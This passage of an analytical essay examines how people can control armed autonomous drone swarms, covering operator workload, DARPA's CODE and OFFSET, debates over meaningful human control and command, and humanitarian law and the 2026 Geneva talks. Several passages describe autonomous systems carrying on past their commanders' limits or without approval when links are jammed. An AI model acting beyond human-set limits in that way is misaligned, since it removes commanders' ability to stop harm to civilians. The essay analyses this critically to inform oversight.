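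A playbook gives an operator familiar behaviours, much as standing procedures do with soldiers. Verbruggen sees a weakness in this, because the tactics reflect the designers' intentions rather than the operator's. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system likewise choose from preset modes. Commanders of Aegis, a naval air-defence system, instead write their own rules for each mission, and the system cannot fire a missile until somebody inserts a physical key. A swarm could follow the Aegis model and let commanders edit the tactics, but then nobody would have tested the edited version.

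An operator can also change the parameters, or numbers, in the drones' rules, such as how far apart they fly. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of animal groups in which each member moves away from very close neighbours, lines up with those a little further off and moves towards more distant ones. Changing the width of these three zones can turn a loose cloud into a rotating ring or a column. But the result also depends on how the members are arranged at the start, so the same change can have different effects each time. Engineers therefore set most parameters during development.

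An operator can influence a swarm by steering one drone as a leader, because its movements affect its neighbours, whose movements affect others. This requires almost continuous contact with little delay. Some designs instead use simulated leaders or predators, or virtual pheromones, modelled on those of ants, to mark areas to search or avoid. These methods suit experts better than novices, because the operator has to know how the swarm will respond.

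If each drone obeys a stop order by itself, an operator can abort a swarm's mission without understanding how the group behaves. Verbruggen cites researchers who doubt that an operator could always abort the mission once a swarm behaves dangerously, but that is too pessimistic in this case. The order must still arrive in time. If it takes three seconds to pass through the swarm and the drones dive at 40 metres a second, it comes too late for any drone within 120 metres of its target. Aborting can also create danger, for instance if forty armed drones all turn for home through the same narrow corridor.

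The design of a swarm limits how much influence any operator can have. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compared four designs:

- **One drone passes on all orders.** This makes the swarm fairly predictable, but losing that drone can cripple it unless another can take over.
- **Several squad leaders pass on orders.** The swarm withstands losses better, but orders take longer to reach everyone as the group grows.
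- **The operator broadcasts a goal and the drones work out the rest.** The swarm responds quickly and no single loss is fatal, but its actions are harder to foresee.
- **Every drone carries the same library of behaviours.** The swarm is both resilient and fairly predictable, but copes badly with situations nobody programmed it for.

No design ranked best on every criterion. The rankings are expert judgements rather than measurements, based on published research, 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 specialists.

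### Workload and reading the swarm

If each drone needs a decision from its operator every ten minutes on average, and each decision takes thirty seconds, twenty drones would keep the operator busy all the time. With forty, half the requests would go unanswered. Orders to the whole group avoid this problem, since an operator can send the same order to forty drones as easily as to twenty.

A swarm gets harder to understand as it grows. Ten drones form 45 pairs that might affect each other, and a hundred form 4,950. Giving the drones more autonomy reduces the operators' work, but Verbruggen warns that too little work is also a problem. Bored operators lose track of the situation, and in an emergency they need time to work out what is happening before they can safely take over.

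Operators also struggle to tell what state a swarm is in. Verbruggen reports that they often judge it by its visible features, which can be misleading. Twenty drones spaced evenly over a town may look ready to attack while they are still exchanging messages to settle which drone will attack which target. Some of the experts in Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's study were more hopeful, because people are good at spotting groups and patterns. This skill would help an operator notice that a swarm has split in two, but would help less in predicting what each half will do next.

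Limited radio capacity also makes a swarm harder to control. If 200 drones each send a 100-byte position report every second, the total is 160 kilobits a second, which a modest radio link can carry. If each sends video at 2 megabits a second, the total is 400 megabits a second, which is far harder to transmit in a war. An operator may therefore know where the drones are but have little idea what they are reacting to.

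### When intervening makes things worse

A correct order can make a swarm perform worse if it comes too early. A swarm sometimes does better if its operator leaves it alone for a while, which researchers call "neglect benevolence". Verbruggen gives the example of a half-scattered swarm that breaks up further when the operator keeps telling it to join together.

For example, two groups of ten drones might be 3 kilometres apart and flying towards each other, closing the gap by 1 kilometre a minute. Each drone can detect others up to 1 kilometre away. The order "gather" makes every drone fly to the midpoint of the drones it can detect and hover there.

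If the operator waits two minutes before sending the order, the groups come within range of each other and the order brings all twenty together. If the operator sends it immediately, each group gathers around its own midpoint and stops. The groups stay 3 kilometres apart, and repeating the order changes nothing because neither group can detect the other.

An operator under pressure who sees a swarm split in two will find it hard to wait before giving an order. Software could help by simulating the order first or delaying it until the right moment, but it would need accurate information about where the drones are and what they can detect. Verbruggen concludes that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks that require constant control or quick decisions, which would exclude many military uses. This conclusion applies less to tasks that a commander can define fully before launch, because they need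 few orders later.

Neglect benevolence is a poor reason to delay an abort, because waiting to stop an attack can kill people, whereas a badly timed order to gather only wastes a few minutes.

### CODE and OFFSET

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried different solutions to these problems in two programmes. In CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a group of unmanned aircraft proposed actions and a human supervisor approved or rejected them. OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) gave the operator a playbook of tactics for a much larger group.

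CODE's aircraft continuously assessed their own condition and surroundings and recommended what the team should do next. The supervisor could tell them to collect more information first. CODE's project manager did not consider it a swarm project. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the aircraft to a basketball team, because each one is sophisticated and has the common plan. Such a group is easier to supervise than a flock of simple machines because a person can read the plan before agreeing to it.

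Approval is only useful if the supervisor has the time and information to disagree. If the aircraft propose an attack every twenty seconds, the supervisor may start approving without checking. If jamming prevents the aircraft from asking for approval, they must either wait or carry on without it. In a 2019 test in Arizona, according to DARPA, CODE's aircraft continued to pursue the mission's goals without live human direction when communications failed, which means the supervisor's approval was not essential to the mission. Before launching armed aircraft, a commander would have to decide which actions they may take without asking.

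OFFSET aimed to let a small infantry unit use up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. Hälterlein explains that its tactics consist of "primitives", simple behaviours that programmers can turn into algorithms. A tactic for securing a building might combine flying to the walls, spreading out evenly and watching for movement. The designers also wanted the swarm to send information back so that the commander could understand what the robots were doing.

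An expert told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli in 2019 that people were still a long way from interacting intuitively with swarms close to that size. Later field trials were more encouraging. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues used body sensors to estimate the workload of a commander supervising more than a hundred OFFSET vehicles. The workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions. The trials show that one trained person can run a large swarm through a prepared exercise, but they are weaker evidence about war, where a few minutes of overload could coincide with a mistaken attack.

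### The case against meaningful human control

Critics say these methods do not give people enough control over the use of force. Their usual standard is meaningful human control, which requires that people can understand, foresee, and limit or stop a weapon's use of force well enough to be accountable for it. The idea has been prominent in Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). At a CCW meeting in 2016, some participants called autonomous swarms "inherently unpredictable", and the chair's summary described it as doubtful that people could keep meaningful control over them.

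States have never agreed on a definition of "meaningful human control". According to Verbruggen, Russia considered the phrase politicising and the United States considered it divisive. The CCW's expert group now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues report that the researchers Ekelhof and Eklund identified four elements that existing definitions share: operators who understand the weapon and the situation, a real opportunity to intervene, a predictable and reliable design, and clear accountability.

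Applied to swarms, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. To control a weapon, a person must be able to foresee roughly what it will do and intervene in time if it goes wrong.
2. Emergence makes a swarm's behaviour impossible to foresee.
3. Speed and jamming make it impossible to intervene in time.
4. Therefore nobody can control a self-organising armed swarm.

The second premise is too strong, because people can often foresee what matters most. A commander may not know which drone will take which route, but may still know that none can attack outside a certain area or after a certain time. The third premise is true of only some attacks. A swarm that circles for an hour before attacking leaves people time to intervene if the communications link works.

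The first premise also sets a stricter standard than armies apply to other weapons. A gunner can't recall an artillery shell, but still controls it in a meaningful sense if he knows where it will land. Operators who can predict a weapon's behaviour well may therefore need fewer opportunities to intervene. A reliable communications link can partly make up for poor prediction, but operators lose control if they have neither.

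Long missions make the critics' argument much stronger. Drones that fly at 60 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in ten minutes, so they could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. In two hours they can travel 120 kilometres, and the circle grows to about 45,000 square kilometres, larger than Switzerland. No commander can know who will be in an area that large two hours later. If the drones choose their own targets there and jamming has cut their link to the commander, the critics are right that nobody meaningfully controls the attack.

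Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reject the idea that swarms inevitably escape human control. They point out that control is spread over many people, including the planners who set objectives, the analysts who study targets and the officers who choose the weapon. They think the debate in Geneva concentrates too much on the moment of attack. This correction is useful because a badly chosen target is dangerous however closely an operator watches the drones. But planning before launch cannot deal with a bus that arrives afterwards, so somebody has to notice it, or the drones have to recognise it reliably and hold back.

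### Mission command

Military officers reply instead that commanders already rely on subordinates they cannot fully predict. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve, sets limits, and leaves the method to subordinates. The practice goes back to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its general philosophy of command. Scharre and others argue that people should command swarms in a similar way.

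The approach lets a platoon that loses radio contact continue, because it knows what its commander wants. It also lets an army react faster than one that must approve every movement. Hälterlein quotes John Schmitt, a US Marine Corps officer, who said in the 1990s that command should keep an organisation "surfing on the edge of being 'out of control'", because he thought organisations were most creative and adaptable in that state.

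But soldiers understand the purpose of an order, which most drones do not. Suppose a commander orders a platoon to stop vehicles from crossing a bridge, and an ambulance arrives with its lights on. The soldiers know that the order was meant to stop enemy reinforcements, so they can let the ambulance through or ask for instructions. A drone programmed to attack vehicles on the bridge will attack the ambulance unless somebody has programmed that exception or trained it to recognise ambulances. A language model might work out the exception from a plain-language order, though Vaid's experiments show that such models do not always follow their instructions.

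Soldiers can also refuse unlawful orders, explain their decisions afterwards and go to prison for their crimes. Punishing a drone would achieve nothing, so responsibility has to rest with people, and the law has to determine which ones.

In a 2020 assessment cited by Hepworth and colleagues, Robert Bunker examined how well the principles of mission command apply to machines. He concluded that mutual trust does not apply, because a machine cannot trust its commander, and that shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative apply only in part. He thought machines were well suited to accepting risk, but this is true only in a narrow sense, because a program that calculates a 10% chance of hitting a civilian has nothing to lose if that happens.

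Mission command has also always let commanders give some subordinates more freedom than others. A sensible commander gives a new platoon narrower orders than one that has trained with the unit for years. By that standard, a swarm should get little discretion over whom to attack until it has been shown to choose targets well in realistic conditions. It could have much more freedom over its routes and formation, where a poor choice is less likely to kill anyone.

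### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues, who work at Australian universities and RAND Australia, propose to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They argue that constant supervision wastes the speed of autonomous machines and relies on radio links that an enemy will attack. Under their proposal, the commander decides what the machine should achieve and how much risk to accept, and the machine chooses how to do it within tested limits. They take the term from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, in which she proposed that commanders write instructions in advance, much as patients do for medical care they may later be unable to discuss.

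The main illustration is a story about an autonomous vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the one that balances speed and concealment. The commander asks it to report if it becomes too exposed, and to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. Slowing down to raise less dust adds only 2–3%, so the vehicle carries on. A fallen tree later forces a 7% detour. The vehicle tries to tell the commander, but the message fails and it takes the detour. The commander approves this afterwards, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

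The story explains the idea clearly, but it is fiction, and the vehicle succeeds because the writers chose that outcome. It is therefore weak support for their revised version of Bunker's assessment, which says machines now satisfy every principle they examined except mutual trust. The story also involves only one unarmed vehicle, whereas in a swarm, twenty vehicles might each take the same sensible detour and block it.

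A more serious problem arises when the vehicle loses contact, because it is then free to go beyond the limit its commander set. This is reasonable for an ambulance with a dying patient, but it would let an enemy give an armed swarm more freedom simply by jamming it. An armed swarm should become more restricted when it loses contact, even though this will sometimes make a mission fail.

"Control" and "command" are also closer than the names suggest. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, but many supporters of the term would also accept limits on time, area and targets that are fixed before launch. A command with such firm limits could satisfy both sides, but if the machine might reinterpret them, the command would not satisfy the critics and should not satisfy a careful commander.

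### The edge of chaos and topsight

Hälterlein sees the new style of command as an attempt to manage the swarm without suppressing what makes it useful. The drones may act against the aims of the mission if commanders intervene too little, but too much intervention destroys their ability to organise themselves and may even cause the behaviour the commanders wanted to prevent, as the early order to gather did. Commanders therefore try to keep the swarm near the "edge of chaos", where it is flexible but still holds together.

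Hälterlein compares controlling a self-organising swarm to the way liberal governments manage a human population. They accept that the population has its own dynamics, encourage it to regulate itself and try not to govern it too much or too little. On this view, the human commander becomes part of a network with the drones, and people and machines share control. Hälterlein argues that looking only at the human's decision or only at the machine's autonomy is therefore a mistake.

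The trade-off is real, but the analysis gives commanders no way to measure how close a swarm is to the edge, and it overstates how widely the trade-off applies. The half-second wait makes the two drones near the hospital more predictable and barely reduces their usefulness. A lock that stops attacks outside a fixed area leaves the drones free to organise themselves inside it. Constant steering is the kind of intervention most likely to ruin a swarm, while good limits set in advance may do little harm.

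Arquilla and Ronfeldt, the RAND analysts who brought swarming into military thought, saw a weakness in copying nature too closely. Ants and bees lack what they called "topsight", a view of the whole situation, and a military force without it might act inefficiently or fail to decide. They doubted that swarms should be fully autonomous and wrote that someone must "retain topsight".

When ants get stuck on the long branch of a bridge, a person looking down would notice the mistake at once. Similarly, a commander with a view of the whole city might see that six drones are about to attack different electricity substations, although each drone has information only about its own target.

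Topsight can be hard to keep in a war. If the commander's picture comes from the drones themselves, jamming cuts off both the picture and the ability to send orders. A separate reconnaissance aircraft could keep watching, but the commander could see the six drones approach the substations and be unable to stop them. That is a good reason to set a limit, before any drone takes off, on how many may attack substations.

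## Does unpredictability make such weapons unlawful?

No rule of international law forbids a weapon merely because people cannot predict everything it will do. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, mainly governs the effects of an attack on the people and objects it protects. But several of its rules can be followed only if somebody can estimate those effects beforehand, so an army that launches a swarm without being able to do so may well break them.

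### What an attacker must foresee

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not. Customary law still binds every state to the basic principles.

| Rule | What it requires | What someone must foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Article 48) | Attack only combatants and military objectives | What kinds of people and objects the weapon will strike |
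| Ban on indiscriminate attacks (Article 51(4)) | Aim at a specific military objective, with a weapon that can be aimed and whose effects the attacker can limit as the Protocol requires | How far the effects could spread |
| Proportionality (Article 51(5)) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | The likely harm and the likely advantage |
| Precautions (Article 57) | Do everything feasible to check targets and reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | What might go wrong, and whether anyone could still stop it |
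| Weapons review (Article 36) | Determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break the law in some or all circumstances | How the weapon will behave in its expected use |

The words "expected" and "feasible" mean that an attacker can rely on probabilities. A gunner doesn't know exactly where a shell will land, only that most shells fall within a certain distance of the target, and that can be enough to satisfy the law. A probabilistic forecast of a swarm's behaviour can therefore be enough too, though no treaty states what probability of hitting civilians is acceptable.

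### A swarm that changes its targets in flight

An army sends eight drones against eight radar vehicles. Seven of the vehicles are in open fields and the eighth is beside a block of flats. Each drone has a different vehicle to attack. If that vehicle has driven away, the drone flies to the nearest intact radar vehicle.

Military radars are lawful targets, so switching from one to another is compatible with distinction. But the drone has to recognise a radar correctly. Analysts checked the original eight vehicles, but a drone that switches may find a ninth that nobody has checked, which could be a television van with a dish on its roof.

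Proportionality is harder to satisfy. The commander expects one small warhead beside the flats to kill 0.5 civilians on average and considers this acceptable for the sake of destroying the radar. But if the four nearest vehicles drive off, their drones all choose the one beside the flats, because it is still intact when they choose. Five warheads explode there, and the average rises to six deaths. If simulations give this a 20% chance, the expected harm is:

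0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.6 deaths

This is more than three times the commander's figure, but the advantage is still one destroyed radar. The law has no formula for weighing the two, and a careful commander would consider the bad outcome as well as the average. In any case, a commander who knew of the simulations could not honestly use 0.5.

The duty to take precautions is the most useful rule here. An engineer could program the swarm so that only one drone may ever attack the vehicle beside the flats. This precaution is feasible because it would take almost no effort, and an army that knew of the problem but didn't change the program would find its inaction hard to defend.

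With that limit in place, and a lock that keeps the drones within a small area, the attack would probably not be indiscriminate, even though nobody could predict which drone would hit which radar. If the drones could instead fly for two hours and attack anything that sent out a radio signal, the army could not limit the effects to military objectives, and the attack would very likely be unlawful however well each drone worked.

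Reviewers who examined only one drone under Article 36 would miss the danger at the flats, because a single drone never sends more than one warhead there. They would have to review the whole swarm and its rule for switching. The article supports this reading because it covers new methods of warfare as well as new weapons, and a way of sharing out targets is arguably a method.

### The Red Cross's case for a ban

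Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and it renewed the call with the UN in August 2026. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes these as weapons whose operators cannot foresee what an attack will do, because of either the weapon's design or something that happens while it is operating.

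Critics argue that humanitarian law binds people, so people must make the judgements it requires, and they cannot judge effects they cannot foresee. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported a draft ban on using these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". The ICRC sees this ban as a way of applying the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks.

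That wording goes slightly beyond Article 51(4), which mentions effects that cannot be limited but not effects that cannot be anticipated. Weapons with one problem usually have the other, but a lock can limit what a swarm does without making it predictable, for example by letting forty small warheads explode only on an empty stretch of sea. The draft's phrase "as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law) probably keeps it from prohibiting such weapons, because the law requires much less detail about explosions at sea than about explosions in a town.

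The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would exclude objects that are military only temporarily, such as a bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians. The restriction would greatly reduce the risk of a swarm switching to a civilian object, since the bus may have changed its use after analysts last checked it. People can change status even faster, for example by surrendering.

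### The case for relying on existing law

Opponents of a new treaty reply that the law already forbids what the ICRC fears, and that commanders can comply by limiting where, when and against what targets the weapons are used. On this view, the eight drones need a better program and a careful commander, but no new rule. A general ban might also prohibit harmless systems, such as a swarm that searches an empty minefield by an unpredictable route.

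Supporters of new rules want many of the same limits. Kayser and Pletsch argue that users need to understand what will trigger an attack and what is in the area, and must be able to restrict the weapon's operation. They compare this to driving, which requires knowing what the pedals do but not how the engine works. They also accept that older air-defence guns such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper raised fewer concerns, because they stay near their operators and fire at simple targets. By this standard, the commander of the eight drones needs to know that a vehicle driving off can send a second warhead to the flats.

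The main disagreement is over who decides whether a swarm is predictable enough. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and there is no common threshold. A treaty could set one, for example by requiring tests of the whole swarm or a limit on the number of attacks. A ban that only repeated the words "as required by IHL" would still leave each state to judge for itself, although it would make it harder to argue that the law does not require foresight.

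### Who is responsible when nobody chose the harm?

Suppose a commander approves a strike by one drone, but five strike beside a block of flats and six people die. No person decided to send five. The drones were following a rule about nearby vehicles that a programmer had written. Conn (2025) warns that when a weapon's components are linked, an error in one can set off further errors, and that complexity grows with the number of components.

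One view is that responsibility stays with the people who launched the weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, attributes this view to the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who replied to critics of autonomous weapons in 2013. Under this view, a commander who sends out a swarm without knowing how it reassigns targets has failed to take precautions and is responsible for that failure. The swarm's autonomy does not excuse the commander, who chose to rely on it.

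Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that this no longer works well. Humanitarian law treats each attack as the result of a single decision, but a swarm's behaviour results from many sensors and machines reacting to one another. If jamming cuts the link, investigators may never learn what the drones detected. International criminal law also generally requires intent, so a court is unlikely to convict a commander whose weapon kills in a way nobody foresaw. He therefore wants enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

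His view of criminal law is well founded. Under Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute, a person is normally guilty only if they meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Knowing of a 20% chance of extra deaths probably falls short of that. Other courts have been stricter with commanders. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. By that standard, a commander who launched after reading the simulations might be guilty, but one who had never heard of the problem probably would not be.

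Criminal guilt is only one kind of responsibility, however. A state is responsible for unlawful attacks by its armed forces even if no individual intended the harm, and it may have to pay compensation. The gap is therefore narrower than Castellanos-Jankiewicz suggests. It is widest when everybody took reasonable precautions and the swarm still did something nobody could have foreseen. There may then be no violation, in which case the victims have no claim against anyone. The same is true of many accidents with ordinary weapons, but if swarms cause such accidents more often, more victims will have no remedy.

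Castellanos-Jankiewicz also overstates the law by treating full prediction of a machine's choices as a legal requirement, since Article 57 requires only what is feasible. His main example, the Russian drone that killed three civilians near a petrol station, does not depend on unpredictable choices. People decided to attack fuel tanks where civilians were likely to be, and a court could examine that decision without knowing anything about the drone's software.

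His proposals are more convincing than that example. If a state had to compensate victims whenever its swarm killed civilians, whether or not anyone was at fault, it would have a financial reason to test the whole group first. Liability for companies is harder to design, because a manufacturer does not choose where an army flies its drones. But the manufacturer knows the rule for switching targets, and could fairly be held liable for hiding that rule or its test results. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the expert group's latest report assigns companies no responsibility.

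### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

A Group of Governmental Experts at the CCW talks in Geneva adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains elements for a possible instrument and is not binding.

An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems, dated 18 December, was fairly strict about prediction. It would have prohibited using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". It would have required states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It also called for measures to keep a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during the mission. The draft mentions neither swarms nor interaction between separate weapons, but its limit on the number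 of attacks would help if it applied to a whole swarm.

The final report left out much of this. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil complained that the report had lost its references to reliability and predictability and failed to recognise the existing prohibition of weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited. Cuba made a similar complaint about predictability, and France said limits on a system's power to change its own mission parameters were also missing. Austria blamed last-minute changes by a few delegations.

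Some requirement for foresight remained. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the same meeting that the report's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and "anticipated effects" in different circumstances. This is weaker than a ban, because an army could understand that its swarm behaves erratically near tall buildings and still fly it there, unless another rule prohibited it.

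The deletions do not change the law. Panama pointed out that the elements cannot override existing obligations, including the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks. Still, it is odd that states which consider existing law sufficient would not accept a sentence restating part of it. This may be because they disagree about what existing law says. Turkey, for example, put on record that the report's "must" provisions reflect only the obligations each state already has, and that it did not accept them as settled customary law.

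Human Rights Watch also wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### How the Review Conference ended

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, had to decide whether to negotiate. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST reports that the expert group will do the work in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether the result should be binding.

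Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that a clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen supported a one-year deadline. The text went through several weaker versions on the final night. In the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

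Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the call for a binding protocol. The majority argued that states did not have automated targeting in mind when they wrote the existing laws of war. Stop Killer Robots published its count of the protocol's supporters under the heading *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

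Russia holds that humanitarian law already applies in full. Its delegate told the September meeting that Russia saw no convincing arguments for preventive restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Its delegate said in September that experts still needed to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified system needs a new review. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that both countries consider existing law sufficient. CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) names Israel as an opponent too.

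The American point about modified systems is serious. A small software update can change how drones share out targets, and lawyers have no agreed test for when such a change makes a swarm a new weapon. But the lack of a test is also a reason to negotiate, since negotiators could write one. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would settle none of the open issues.

Singapore objected to rushing on more practical grounds, arguing that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. But waiting for agreement in the CCW is not very effective either, because its consensus rule lets a single state block any text. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did so, leaving the CCW and concluding separate treaties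 in 1997 and 2008, though the United States and Russia joined neither.

### Harm that arises between weapons

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions govern attacks, and an attack can involve any number of weapons. A commander who launches eight drones together must legally consider what all eight may do. Article 36 is more of a problem, because armies usually review each product separately when they buy it.

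The expert group's new definition could let states treat a swarm as one weapon and review it as a whole. It covers any "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can choose and attack a target without its operator's intervention. Eight drones that divide targets among themselves fit this description.

The same wording may cover too much. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari compares it with earlier drafts, which required the parts to be "functionally integrated". Under those drafts, a weather station that sent data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording allows the parts to work together much more loosely. In a network where any sensor can pass a target to any launcher, the parts that make up "the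 weapon" may change from one attack to the next, and it may not be possible to determine them beforehand. Sari suggests that sensors that are not themselves weapons might then need a legal review.

The definition may also leave out some swarms that it should cover. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said shortly before the report's adoption that the definition covers a system that chooses targets from a category, such as radar vehicles in general. By the chair's account, it appears not to cover a system if people have picked out the specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. A swarm that may attack only the eight vehicles on the analysts' list could therefore fall outside the definition. It could still send five drones to the flats, because that danger comes from how the drones share out the vehicles, not from who chose them. The general rules on attacks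 would still apply, but a new instrument built on this definition might not.

Systems built by different teams are harder to review. An army with twenty types of autonomous system has 190 possible pairs, and reviewing every pair in every setting would be a huge task. It would be more realistic to review the combinations that commanders plan to use, such as the navy's drones and jammer, and to repeat the review when either system changes.

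The harm from separate attacks can also add up. Two brigades might each send a swarm with permission to destroy three electricity substations in a city that can lose only three without a blackout. Each attack might be proportionate by itself, but together they could cut power to the hospitals. The law requires each commander to consider foreseeable harm, including harm made worse by an attack the commander knows about. But if neither brigade knows about the other's plan, only a headquarters above both can set a limit that works.

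Humanitarian law is least useful when opposing swarms trigger each other's attacks. Two patrols of drones could destroy each other over a disputed border without hitting a civilian or breaking any rule on distinction, proportionality or precautions. If the governments then went to war over the incident, other law, such as the UN Charter, would govern their decision to use force. But the Charter is written for states that choose to use force, and it does not require testing how one country's drones will react to another's.
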